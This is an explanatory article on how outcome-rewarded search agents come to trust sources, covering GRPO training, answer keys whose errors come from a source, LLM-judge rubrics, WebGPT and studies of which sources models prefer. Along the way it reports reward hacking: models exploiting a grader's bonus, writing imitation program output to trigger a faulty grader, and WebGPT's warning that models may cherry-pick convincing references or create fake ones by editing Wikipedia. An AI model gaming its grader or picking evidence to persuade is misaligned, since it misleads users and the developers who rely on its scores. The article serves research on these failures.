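# How search agents rewarded for right answers learn which sources to trust

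## What is a search agent, and how is it trained?

A search agent is a language model that looks things up before it answers. It writes a query, reads the results from a search engine or document collection, and then either searches again or replies. Some agents reply in a few words. Others, called deep research agents, such as OpenAI's deep research and Google's Gemini Deep Research, write long reports with citations.

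*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search agent as a language model that determines when, where and how to search. Earlier systems usually retrieved documents once and wrote an answer from them. The first search agents followed procedures that developers had written into the prompt, or imitated recorded examples of good searches. More recent ones mostly learn by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. For most search agents the score is an outcome reward, which depends on the final answer and not on how the agent reached it. But people who read the answer also depend on the pages behind it. Does an agent trained this way come to prefer reliable sources, or whichever sources raise its score, or does reliability play no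 part in what it learns?

### One question through the loop

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the full record of a trained model answering a question about the city and state where the singer behind a perfume called Curious was born. The model first writes that it has to find out whose perfume this is. It then writes the query "Curious fragrance information" between two markers. When the software around the model detects the closing marker, it runs the search and pastes the results into the text, and the model continues writing from there. One passage names Britney Spears. The model then searches for her birthplace and gets a passage that gives McComb, Mississippi. It now has its answer, but before giving it, the model runs a third search, on McComb itself, which Jin and colleagues interpret as self-verification. A comparison model trained without a search engine guessed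 that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

A rollout is one complete attempt, from first query to final answer. In Search-R1's rollouts, the agent never opens a page, because the search tool returns passages directly. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) added that step. Each search returns ten results from the live web, each with a title, an address and a snippet, and the agent picks which to open. A second model reads each opened page segment by segment, passes back the relevant parts, and may stop early if the first segments look irrelevant. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent that also chooses among tools and attaches citations to its sentences. Across these systems, an agent can choose a source at five points.

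| Point in the loop | What the agent settles there | In the perfume question |
|---|---|---|
| Query wording | Which pages can turn up at all | "Spears birthplace" favours biographies; "Spears birth record" would favour archives |
| Tool | Which collection it searches | An encyclopedia, the open web, a newspaper archive |
| Result opened | Which of the listed pages it reads | The encyclopedia entry or the fan site |
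| Passage relied on | Which statement wins if two pages disagree | McComb or some other town |
| Page cited | Which page the reader sees as evidence | Possibly not the page that supplied the answer |

An agent's choice of tool can determine its source before it reads anything. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, gave their agent four retrieval tools (web search, a page browser, a fixed local collection and a knowledge graph) and point out that such tools differ in coverage and reliability. DR Tulu's agent used its paper-search tool 90% of the time on a set of scientific questions, but on general questions it used web search and browsing for about 55% of its calls. Developers sometimes make the choice themselves. For example, R1-Searcher, another early agent, restricted every query to English Wikipedia.

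### What the score measures

At each point in a rollout, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and samples one. Reinforcement learning adjusts these probabilities to make the text of high-scoring rollouts more likely. The score is the model's only guidance on what a good search looks like, so its exact definition matters a great deal.

Search-R1's reward is about as simple as a reward can be:

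r(x, y) = EM(a_pred, a_gold)

Here x is the question, y is the whole rollout, a_pred is the final answer extracted from y, and a_gold is the stored reference answer, or answer key. EM (exact match) is 1 if a_pred and a_gold match and 0 otherwise. The rollout includes the queries and retrieved passages, but EM compares only a_pred with a_gold.

Many later systems use a softer measure, the word-level F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the key with the share of the key's words that appear in the answer. "McComb" alone would get 0 under exact match. Under F1 it gets 0.67, since all of its words are in the key and half of the key's words are in it. DeepResearcher uses F1, with a score of −1 for a rollout that breaks the required format. Ma and colleagues give the common pattern as

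R = λ·R_format + (1−λ)·R_answer

where R_format checks that the markers and tool calls are well formed, R_answer checks the final answer, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. Search-R1 is the case λ = 0.

Neither formula includes a term for the source. Suppose one rollout takes "McComb, Mississippi" from a birth register, a second takes it from a fan forum, and a third recalls it from model memory (what the model knows from training) and runs searches that don't affect its answer. All three receive the same reward. To guard against the third case, Zheng and colleagues sampled ten answers to each candidate question from the untrained model and dropped the question if any contained the right answer, which left 80,000 training questions. They also removed questions of opinion and questions whose answers change over time. This makes marking easier, but it also removes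 many of the questions on which a careful reader would think hardest about which sources to trust.

In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) note that under these rewards a missing answer earns zero, the same as a wrong one, so an agent gets no credit for abstaining, or declining to answer, when the evidence is weak.

### From a score to a change in behaviour

A single number for a whole rollout still has to become an adjustment to thousands of individual words. The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *KnowGPO*, call it the dominant baseline among open-source search agents. For each question, the current model produces a group of rollouts and the grader (whatever gives the score) marks each one. The algorithm then compares each reward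 with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The result, A_i, is the rollout's advantage. Every token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote in rollout i receives this value. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely next time, and a negative one makes them less likely. A cap limits the size of each update, and a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference version of itself.

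Suppose two of the group's eight rollouts are right. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. The squared deviations from the mean average (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. Each right rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. (Some implementations compute the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.) If six of the eight had been right, each right rollout would have gotten +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so a right answer is reinforced more strongly on a hard question than on an easy one.

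Suppose one of the two right rollouts opened a fan forum, found the wrong town there, then opened an encyclopedia and answered from that. The decision to open the forum gets +1.73, the same as the decision to open the encyclopedia. If one of the six wrong rollouts made a good query and found an excellent page, but the model then misread the page, the query still gets −0.58. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a table in which the search query, the analysis and the final answer all get the same advantage.

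Over many questions, some of this unfairness averages out. Training strengthens a habit if it appears more often in right rollouts than in wrong rollouts for the same question. An outcome reward can therefore teach a model to prefer reliable sources only if good pages lead to the keyed answer more often than the poor pages used by other rollouts in the group. Huang and colleagues also point out that a group with tied scores produces no outcome advantage. If all eight rollouts are right, the model learns nothing from the question, even if four relied on a birth register and four on the forum.

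Jin and colleagues mask the text of retrieved pages, excluding it from the training updates, so that training changes the model's own words and does not teach it to reproduce web pages. Masking also raised the average accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter model across seven question sets from 0.343 to 0.431.

By default, Search-R1 uses an older algorithm than GRPO called PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which trains a second model to predict the expected score instead of taking a group average. In Jin and colleagues' tests, GRPO learned faster but sometimes collapsed late in training, and Xu and colleagues also found it the least stable of three common algorithms. The choice of algorithm affects how smoothly training runs, but it doesn't make the reward depend on the source. According to Chen and colleagues, most systems are still trained on a single right-or-wrong score at the end.

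### Which pages, and which grader?

The collection an agent searches during training limits how much it can learn about sources. Search-R1 searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018, receives three passages per query and may take at most four actions. It can learn to phrase queries and pick out the relevant passage, but because everything it reads comes from one encyclopedia with one set of editorial rules, it never has to choose between publishers such as a health agency and a supplement shop.

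DeepResearcher's agent does face that choice, because it searches the live web. At each training step it attempts 256 questions sixteen times each, with up to ten tool calls per attempt. To support this, Zheng and colleagues needed a cluster of 50 servers, a way to retry when websites blocked the crawler, and a store of recent search results to limit costs. On Bamboogle, a question set that goes beyond Wikipedia, another language model judged 72.8% of the agent's answers correct, against 57.6% for the better Search-R1 model. The comparison is a little unfair, since Search-R1 could consult only Wikipedia during the test, and accuracy doesn't show which pages the answers came from. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that the answers to their main question sets ultimately come from Wikipedia. An agent on the open web could therefore do well in training by going to Wikipedia or one of its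 many copies.

Some developers now compromise by training agents on a copy of the web. *LiteResearcher* (2026) identifies the noise and instability of the real web as the main bottleneck in training, and replaces the real web with a virtual copy. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) describes an agent that trains on ClueWeb22, a frozen snapshot of the web, and then moves to live search. Frozen pages make experiments repeatable and, unlike a copy of Wikipedia, they come from many publishers.

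The other feature is the grader. An answer key works for a town or a date. It does not work for a ten-page report, and even on open-ended research tasks of more modest length *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) finds that feedback from a language model makes a much better training reward than F1. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, usually works from a rubric, a list of criteria. DR Tulu's score for a report y on question x is

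S(x, y) = Σ w_k · Judge(r_k, y) / Σ (positive w_k)

where r_k is a criterion, w_k its weight, and the judge returns 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for a commercial product: a reasoning model graded responses against true answers where these existed and against rubrics where they did not. A rubric could contain a line about the quality of sources, and some newer rewards do score it, but nothing in the method requires one. For commercial systems outsiders mostly cannot check, as Zheng and colleagues complain.

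DR Tulu also has a separate reward for citations. A judge rates whether the cited snippets support each claim (fully, partly or not at all) and whether they are relevant to it. These two ratings make up 60% of the citation reward. The other 40% is the share of citations that point to a snippet the agent retrieved. A false statement on a poor website can earn the full citation reward if the agent repeats it faithfully.

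### Relevance, support, authority and reliability

The citation reward measures two properties of a page but not two others that readers tend to assume go with them. Suppose the search for Spears's birthplace turns up a profile in a famous magazine that gives the birthplace as New Orleans, but the magazine compiles such profiles from old publicity material without checking them, and a third of the dates and places in them are wrong.

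The page is *relevant* because it deals with the question. It has *authority* because it looks trustworthy and its publisher has a name. Whether it gives *support* depends on the sentence that cites it. If the agent cites it for the claim that Spears comes from New Orleans, the page fully supports the claim, even though the claim is false. The same page would not support the true claim that she comes from McComb. The page lacks *reliability*, which is how often a source's statements are true across its record, so one correct answer does not establish it. A county's birth register scanned onto a bare web page might be the reverse case, with a nearly perfect record but nothing in its appearance to suggest that it can be trusted.

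Automatic measures can miss even the simpler properties. One retrieval signal that Huang and colleagues tested checks whether the keyed answer appears anywhere in a retrieved document, but they caution that the string can occur in an unrelated passage. A page about McComb's railway would pass this check for the perfume question. It is harder to catch a source that seems authoritative but is wrong. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests research agents with documents that are "apparently credible but factually false". *DeepStress* (2026), which also tests agents with degraded evidence, recommends that designers of search agents consider source reliability explicitly. With an exact-match reward, an agent learns to prefer reliable sources only to the extent that good pages happen to correlate with keyed answers.

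## Why might rewarding right answers teach the wrong lesson about sources?

Suppose an agent can take its answer from one of two sources, A or B. Let π be the probability that it follows A, and let R_A and R_B be the shares of training questions on which following A or B earns the reward. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average push towards A in one training step (measured on the log-odds of choosing it) is proportional to

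π(1 − π)(R_A − R_B)

GRPO changes the size of this push but not its direction. Training therefore increases the agent's reliance on A in proportion to A's lead in reward. A's reliability does not appear in the formula. That reliability equals R_A if the grader rewards every true answer and no false ones, but otherwise the two can differ.

This leaves three possible results. The agent may come to prefer reliable sources because those led to the most reward in training. It may come to prefer sources that led to reward for another reason, such as an encyclopedia that the writers of the answer key also used. Or, if all the sources it met in training led to about the same reward, it may keep whatever leanings it had before. A test marked against the same kind of key can't distinguish these agents, and the one that favours the key writers' encyclopedia may well get the highest score. To distinguish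 them, an experimenter needs questions on which the high-scoring source is wrong.

### When the key comes from one of the sources

Suppose an answer key is correct 92% of the time. Source A is correct 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of the key's. The key's writers worked from source B, so B matches the key 97% of the time. The other 3% are copying errors and later edits, which are equally common among the key's correct and incorrect entries. Assume for now that when A and the key are both wrong, they never give the same answer.

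An agent that follows source A earns the reward only when both A and the answer key are right, which happens about 87% of the time (0.95 × 0.92). An agent that follows source B earns it 97% of the time. But B is right only about 89% of the time (0.97 × 0.92), because it shares most of the key's errors. If the key were perfect, an agent would earn the reward more often by following A than by following B.

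| Source | How often it is true | Reward with the key copied from B | Reward with a perfect key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| B | 89% | 97% | 89% |

The assumption about wrong answers hardly matters, because even on a yes-or-no question, where two wrong answers always match, A's reward rises by only 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004. The damage comes from the errors that B shares with the key. Errors in the key are fairly harmless when they are independent of the sources. Suppose source C is true 80% of the time and, like A, has no connection to the key. C earns 0.80 × 0.92 = 0.74, so A still beats it by 14 points, compared with 15 under a perfect key.

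Correcting some of those errors may not be enough. If the developers fixed half of the wrong entries, B would still earn 0.93 and A 0.91. The two earn the same reward, 0.92, only when the developers have fixed five of every eight wrong entries, making the key 97% true. In the extreme case, source B is a web page that reproduces the key, so it always matches, errors included.

### What happens inside a group of rollouts

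Suppose four of a group's eight rollouts follow source A and four follow source B. If only B matches the answer key, the rewards are four ones and four zeros, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The rollouts that followed B get an advantage of +1, and those that followed A get −1. If both sources match the key, or neither does, all eight rewards are equal and every advantage is 0.

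In the worked example, both sources match the answer key on about 848 of 1,000 questions, and neither matches it on about 4. B alone matches on 122 and A alone on 26. Only these questions, about 15% of the total, show any difference between the sources, and more than four in five of them favour B. On 74 of the 122 questions that favour B, A's answer is true and the key is false, so training penalises the rollouts that found the true answer.

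If every page in the training collection gives the same answer, no question can teach the agent which sources to trust, and if the collection has no unreliable pages, the agent can't learn how to treat them. Huang and colleagues described their agent's tool as a generic web search but connected it to a fixed retriever over KILT, an archived copy of Wikipedia. If developers later connect such an agent to the open web, how it treats unreliable pages will depend on something other than its search training.

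Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, observed how an outcome reward shifts trust in a setting simple enough that the best choice can be calculated exactly. Their models played text puzzles in which, for example, a torch usually melts a wall of ice but sometimes fails by bad luck. In a few games the wall has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After each failure, the model has to weigh what it learned earlier against what it has just seen. Before reinforcement learning, the models divided probability between the tools almost exactly as an ideal statistician would. After two failures of a normally dependable torch, they gave the hammer 56%. After GRPO training with an outcome reward, they gave it 77%, because switching was now more likely to work. After a single failure, when the torch was still more likely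 to work, training lowered the hammer's share from 22% to 10%.

The reward was for good bets, not accurate degrees of belief, so it strengthened moderate leanings. A search agent in the worked example would probably drift the same way, towards following B nearly every time, rather than dividing its trust to reflect rewards of 97% and 87%.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also found that training can miss a better option if the model rarely tries it. When the earlier training data contained the switch in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and reinforcement learning made switching rarer. A run had a 50% chance of learning to switch once about 35 groups were expected to contain a successful switch, and 15 of 20 further runs learned it with four to eight times as much training. The models were small, with at most 85 million parameters, and read no documents. But tied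 groups affect a search agent's training in the same way. If the agent almost never opens the county birth register, training may do little to make it open the register more often, even if the register is always right.

### How wrong are real answer keys?

An error rate of 8% is plausible. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) searched the web for current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five older question sets. The share of these questions with out-of-date answers in the key ranged from 24% in Natural Questions to 64% in BoolQ. One key still gave China as the world's most populous country. Depending on the model and the question set, models gave up-to-date answers that were marked wrong under the old key on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. Human reviewers agreed with only about 90% of the answers found by search, so the true figures could be somewhat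 different. Developers can leave out time-sensitive questions, as Zheng and colleagues did for DeepResearcher.

The supporting passages that come with BoolQ's questions are a real example of a source that shares the key's errors. Without the passages, one model's answers agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the key. With the passages, they agreed with the key 12.2 points more often than with current facts. The passages and the key date from the same time, so a model that relies on the passages repeats the key's outdated answers and scores well for it. A reward based on this key would favour an old copy of a page over the updated version.

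An answer key can also be too narrow. *Bathys* (2026), a report on a search agent, lists faults in the official answers to BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts. For one question, the official answer is the actor Rishi Kapoor, but Matthew Modine also fits the description. If a training key accepted only Kapoor, it would penalise an agent for trusting an accurate page about Modine.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, reports that the kind of error affects training more than the number of errors. Random errors mostly slow learning down. In one experiment cited in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Errors that a model can learn to trigger do more harm, even when they are rare at first.

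Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this directly by training models on sums of decimal numbers with known faults built into the grader. When the grader made moderate numbers of random errors, training took longer but ended at about the same accuracy. When it accepted any answer close enough to the right one, almost every rollout earned the reward by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off below the level reached with a correct grader. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the model began writing imitation program output with arbitrary numbers, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

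An answer key copied from B resembles the grader that accepted near misses. The agent can trigger the error by following B, but most of its answers stay right because B is usually right. If the agent relied entirely on B, it would be right 89% of the time, compared with 95% if it relied on A, but its developers would see only its score of 97%.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, with a measurable loss at 20–30% and no safe threshold. Other experiments had more reassuring results. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference to the type of error, since the wrong labels in *Noisy Data* were the model's own mistakes, whereas the other experiments flipped rewards at random. If this explanation is right, an answer key that contains popular misconceptions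 is worse than one with the same number of typing errors, because the model has probably memorized the misconceptions too. Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, and Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of faulty graders for agents that work over many steps.

### When a right answer does teach reliability

The argument does not imply that outcome rewards always mislead. They should teach an agent to prefer reliable sources under the following conditions:

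- The key is correct, or at least its errors are independent of the errors in the sources.
- The sources disagree on a good number of training questions, and the agent tries more than one of them.
- Reliable sources have visible signs that set them apart from unreliable ones.

An agent chooses a page from the text it can see, which includes the title, the address, the snippet and perhaps the page itself. If a true page and a false page look the same, the agent can be rewarded for picking the true one but learns no rule it can apply to the next question. If the pages differ in visible signs that are only loosely tied to reliability, the agent learns to follow those signs. For example, if government addresses did well in training, the agent would favour them, which would serve readers well on census figures but perhaps badly on a government's account of its own failures.

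Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, ran an experiment that met some of these conditions. They trained three models with GRPO on factual questions, rewarding only correct answers and mixing correct search results with ones containing planted false answers. They then planted plausible false answers in the results for new questions and counted how often each model repeated them. The rate fell from 83.1% to 80.6% for Qwen3-30B but rose from 68.8% to 71.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 67.2% to 68.1% for Gemma-4-31B. Accuracy with correct results hardly changed.

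A correct answer key and some false pages were not enough, at least at this scale of training. Part of the reason may be that the false answers lacked visible signs. Another model had rewritten the test's search results so that the false answer fitted into the text, and often the agent could have recognised it only from its own memory. Or the training may have been too short; the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

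### WebGPT and the human grader

The worry that rewards can teach a model the wrong lesson about sources goes back to one of the first language models that learned to use a browser. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to run Bing searches, follow links, scroll through pages and quote passages. The model then wrote a short answer citing the quoted passages. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, such as why some words count as bad. Such questions have no answer key, so people had to judge the answers.

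Contractors recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of how to research and answer a question in the same browser. They also made about 21,500 comparisons between two answers to the same question. Nakano and colleagues trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations, and trained a reward model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Their best system used rejection sampling, in which the imitating model wrote 64 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. Contractors preferred these answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

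The best system therefore did not use reinforcement learning, though Nakano and colleagues tried it with the same reward model. Contractors preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning to the one trained only by imitation 58% of the time, compared with 68% for rejection sampling, and combining the two methods added little. Both methods favour answers that the reward model scores highly, but rejection sampling only selects among finished answers and does not change the model that writes them. *WebGPT* is thus better evidence about the incentive than about how reinforcement learning affects source choice.

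The contractors checked whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge. They did not research the facts themselves, because Nakano and colleagues thought this would be too difficult and subjective. The procedure included a rating for the trustworthiness of the references, but for most of the project contractors had to give it in only a tenth of the comparisons. The reward model learned only from the overall preference, so a trustworthy source could raise the score only by making a contractor like the whole answer better. For a human grader, then, R_A in the formula is the rate at which people prefer answers that cite A.

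Nakano and colleagues warned that this procedure gives models an incentive to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even when those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more contested questions. They also considered that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. If the model ever did this by chance, reinforcement learning would probably make it do so more often. They judged the actual risk very low because WebGPT's browser could not submit forms.

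Nakano and colleagues cite WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question as an early sign of cherry-picking, but the evidence is thin. They wrote sceptical, neutral and believing versions of questions about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. The believing versions, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?", seemed to produce more inaccurate answers, but they considered the sample too small for a firm conclusion. They found no clear sign that the wording changed whether the model endorsed the belief, and all the models rejected the beliefs more often than they endorsed them. The test also did not measure whether the model had left out references on the other side.

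Another finding by Nakano and colleagues points the opposite way. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular falsehoods, WebGPT gave true answers 75% of the time and did better than GPT-3. They believe this is because Bing's filtering of search results and their own instructions to contractors gave WebGPT an incentive to prefer reliable sources. They did not test the two influences separately. If Bing's filtering explains most of the result, the model may have learned little about reliability and simply seen fewer bad pages. Some bad pages still got through, and when asked whether people who dream of doing something and make a wish will succeed, WebGPT replied that one can make a wish come true "by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues suggest that such failures occur because TruthfulQA's questions differ from the training questions, and they recommend training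 on deliberately misleading ones.

Reinforcement learning can find a grader's weaknesses within a few hundred training steps. In a later experiment, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with an LLM judge and added a bonus whenever an answer had one chosen feature, such as particular words or praise of itself. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, after between 68 and 478 steps. It tended to learn this sooner when the feature was more closely associated with good answers early in training. On a set of medical questions, a feature about equally common in good and bad answers took 68 steps, while one with about half the odds of appearing in good answers as in bad ones took 460. In the other two runs, the model never exploited the bonus, possibly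 because it hardly ever produced the feature by chance.

Wang and colleagues did not study citations, and six runs is a small sample. But references to well-known publishers probably appear more often in good answers than in bad ones. If a grader also gives some credit for the name alone, the agent could learn to prefer well-known publishers early in training, and this would look like good judgment as long as those publishers were right.

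Nakano and colleagues propose debate as a remedy, in which developers train models to find evidence for and against a claim. If one model cited the magazine profile that gives Britney Spears's birthplace as New Orleans, its opponent could win by producing the birth register from McComb. Debate therefore makes it harder to leave out inconvenient evidence, but the grader would still have to recognise that a plain scan of a register deserves more trust than a famous magazine.

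## Which sources do language models trust before search training?

Before search training, a model already trusts some sources more than others. It picked up these leanings from the text it learned to predict (pretraining) and from the later training that made it an assistant. They affect what search training can do, because the push towards a source is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is how often the model already follows that source. A model that follows a source half the time gets a push about thirteen times as strong as one that follows it 2% of the time.

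These leanings also make trained agents hard to interpret. An agent that favours government pages over blogs may have learned that preference from the reward, or may have had it before search training. To find out, an experimenter has to give the same model the same test before and after that training. Most of the evidence about models before search training comes from simpler tests, in which a model reads a few labelled passages and chooses between them without searching.

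### Government first, social media last

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested which of two contradictory sources a model follows. They took fictional people, buildings and events from an existing dataset and changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of equally plausible tables. For example, two tables might differ only in a woman's nationality. They also invented the sources: civil registries and other agencies, local newspapers, ordinary people, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505. Because the subjects and sources are all fictional, a model can't answer from memory or rely on a particular newspaper's reputation.

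The model chooses between the two answers first without sources and then with them. Its preference is the change in probability:

SP = P(A | sources shown) − P(A | no sources)

For example, if a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 62% when a registry backs A and a social media user backs B, its preference for the registry is 12 percentage points. Every pair appears in both orders because many models favor the first or the second option regardless of its content.

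All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. Overall, they ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government sources and newspapers above individuals and social media users. All the models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

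The experiment measures how models respond to authority. It can't show whether their ranking of sources matches the sources' reliability, because neither table in a pair is true, although a civil registry is probably a better guide to someone's date of birth than a stranger on social media. Schuster and colleagues also let the models answer "Can't be answered", which would have been reasonable, but most models rarely did. OLMo-2 32B gave this option a probability of 0.2%, while Qwen2.5-32B gave it 59% without sources and 46% with them. An outcome reward that gives no credit for abstention would not teach models to abstain more often.

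### Repeating a claim can reverse the ranking

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against a social media claim that appeared more than once.

| What supported the social media claim | Average change in preference | Which side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |
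| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

The models responded strongly to a second copy of the text, even when it came from the same user, but barely responded to a second source, which can be a good reason to change one's mind. An agent on the open web could face this problem often, since websites copy from each other and one false statement can appear in several search results.

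Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning one small model worked better. The models had to answer without reasoning step by step, so an agent that reasons first might do better than these results suggest.

### What a publisher's name adds

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six providers on their preferences among real news outlets, research journals and online shops. One set of tests asked a model directly which of two sources was better. Another showed it two versions of the same story or paper, or the same product twice, with different source labels, and asked it to choose. A consistent preference in the second set has to come from the labels, because the content is equivalent and the order varies.

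Most of the larger models had strong preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed with each other. Some preferences were sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when its label was on a health paper, but 19% when it was on a computer vision paper. Other preferences depended on how the name was written. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name and in 53% when it saw the account name @apfactcheck. Asking models about their preferences is unreliable, since their answers often differed from their choices. For instance, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour outlets with fewer followers when asked, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when choosing articles.

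Khan and colleagues also used real articles about 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that pairs coverage from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They asked each model to pick the article with the best journalistic standards. Most models with strong preferences favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and showing the outlets' names increased the tilt against right-leaning articles. When they swapped the names, models chose right-leaning articles more readily if they were labelled with left-leaning or centrist outlets, so the tilt depended more on the outlet's name than on the article's viewpoint.

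This preference may be reasonable, since the outlets' names are useful evidence if those outlets are more accurate on average. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preference is desirable. But the swaps show that attaching a respected name to an article can lead a model to choose it when it otherwise wouldn't, which would also help a site that impersonates a respected publisher.

Telling the models to set aside preconceptions about outlets had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist ones. Prompts worked better when they gave a model something to look for. In a separate test on Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time when told to focus on price, up from 48%.

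### Where these leanings come from

Language models' preferences among sources may come from pretraining, since different developers train on much of the same web text and their models end up with similar preferences. *Taken out of context* (2023) shows how a model could learn whom to trust from text alone. The training text contained conflicting descriptions of fictional chatbots from two news sources, along with unattributed descriptions that matched one of the two. The trained model gave the answers of the source that the unattributed descriptions matched. This works well when the rest of the text is right, but if it repeats a popular error, the model would learn to trust the sources that share that error.

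Larger models may absorb more of this. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) compared answers from Google's PaLM-2 with the verdicts of fact-checking articles. Agreement rose from near chance in the smallest version to as much as 80% in larger ones. But the preferences can't be explained simply by counting how often an outlet is mentioned alongside journalistic standards. Khan and colleagues searched ten collections of pretraining text for documents containing both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared with the phrase more often than CNN and the BBC did, yet it ranked low and they ranked high.

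Later training also affects which sources a model trusts. Khan and colleagues compared two models built on the same Llama 3.1 base, one that Meta had trained to follow instructions and one that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning examples from its R1 model. They calculated each outlet's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. Across outlets in their US political news set, the standard deviation of win rates was 19 percentage points for Meta's model and 4 for DeepSeek's, which hardly distinguished between outlets. A study of search training therefore needs the exact model that training started from, because another model with the same pretraining may have different leanings. Khan and colleagues did not trace the preferences to a particular stage of training.

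### Recognising authority and using it

In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) asked five models to rate the authority of 10,000 web domains and compared the ratings with PageRank, which scores a site highly if other well-linked sites link to it. Qwen3-32B's best ranking, made from the domain names alone, had a correlation of 0.75 with PageRank, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. They also had models rank people and works by fame, which they measured by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on each. The best correlations were about 0.9 for basketball players and films, but only about 0.5 for songs.

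Qwen3-32B picked the domain with the higher PageRank 99% of the time when the two domains were far apart in PageRank, but only 37% of the time when they were close, which is worse than guessing. Adding text from the pages raised the lower figure to 73%, but in lists of ten domains the extra text made the rankings worse. Yao and colleagues suggest that long passages draw a model's attention to style and other surface features.

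PageRank is a doubtful standard. The education department of Xinjiang, a region of China, has a PageRank of 2 out of 9, but Qwen3-32B gave its site a 9. The model's score is probably more accurate, because PageRank depends on links and few sites link to a regional government department. But the model also gave a 6 to Tieba, an open discussion forum with a PageRank of 0, apparently mistaking fame for authority.

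Yao and colleagues then tested whether these ratings improve answers. They wrote 120 yes-or-no questions, such as whether vitamin D can effectively prevent heart disease and cancer, and collected ten web pages for each, chosen to mix high and low PageRank. A model either read all ten pages or first scored them and kept the best. It scored them by relevance, by usefulness for answering the question, or by authority, judging authority from the web addresses alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model kept one page.

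| Model | All ten pages | Most relevant | Most useful | Most authoritative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | 48 | 52 | 67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58 | 52 | 60 | 77 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55 | 63 | 65 | 70 |
| Llama-3-8B | 51 | 38 | 49 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58 | 43 | 52 | 63 |

All five models answered more questions correctly when sources were chosen by authority than when they read everything, by between 7 and 22 questions out of 120. Reading fewer sources does not explain the gain, because choosing by relevance also shortened the list but usually made the answers worse. However, the test favours authority, because Yao and colleagues chose subjects on which obscure sites are often misleading. For a question about a local club, the club's own little-known page might be the best source.

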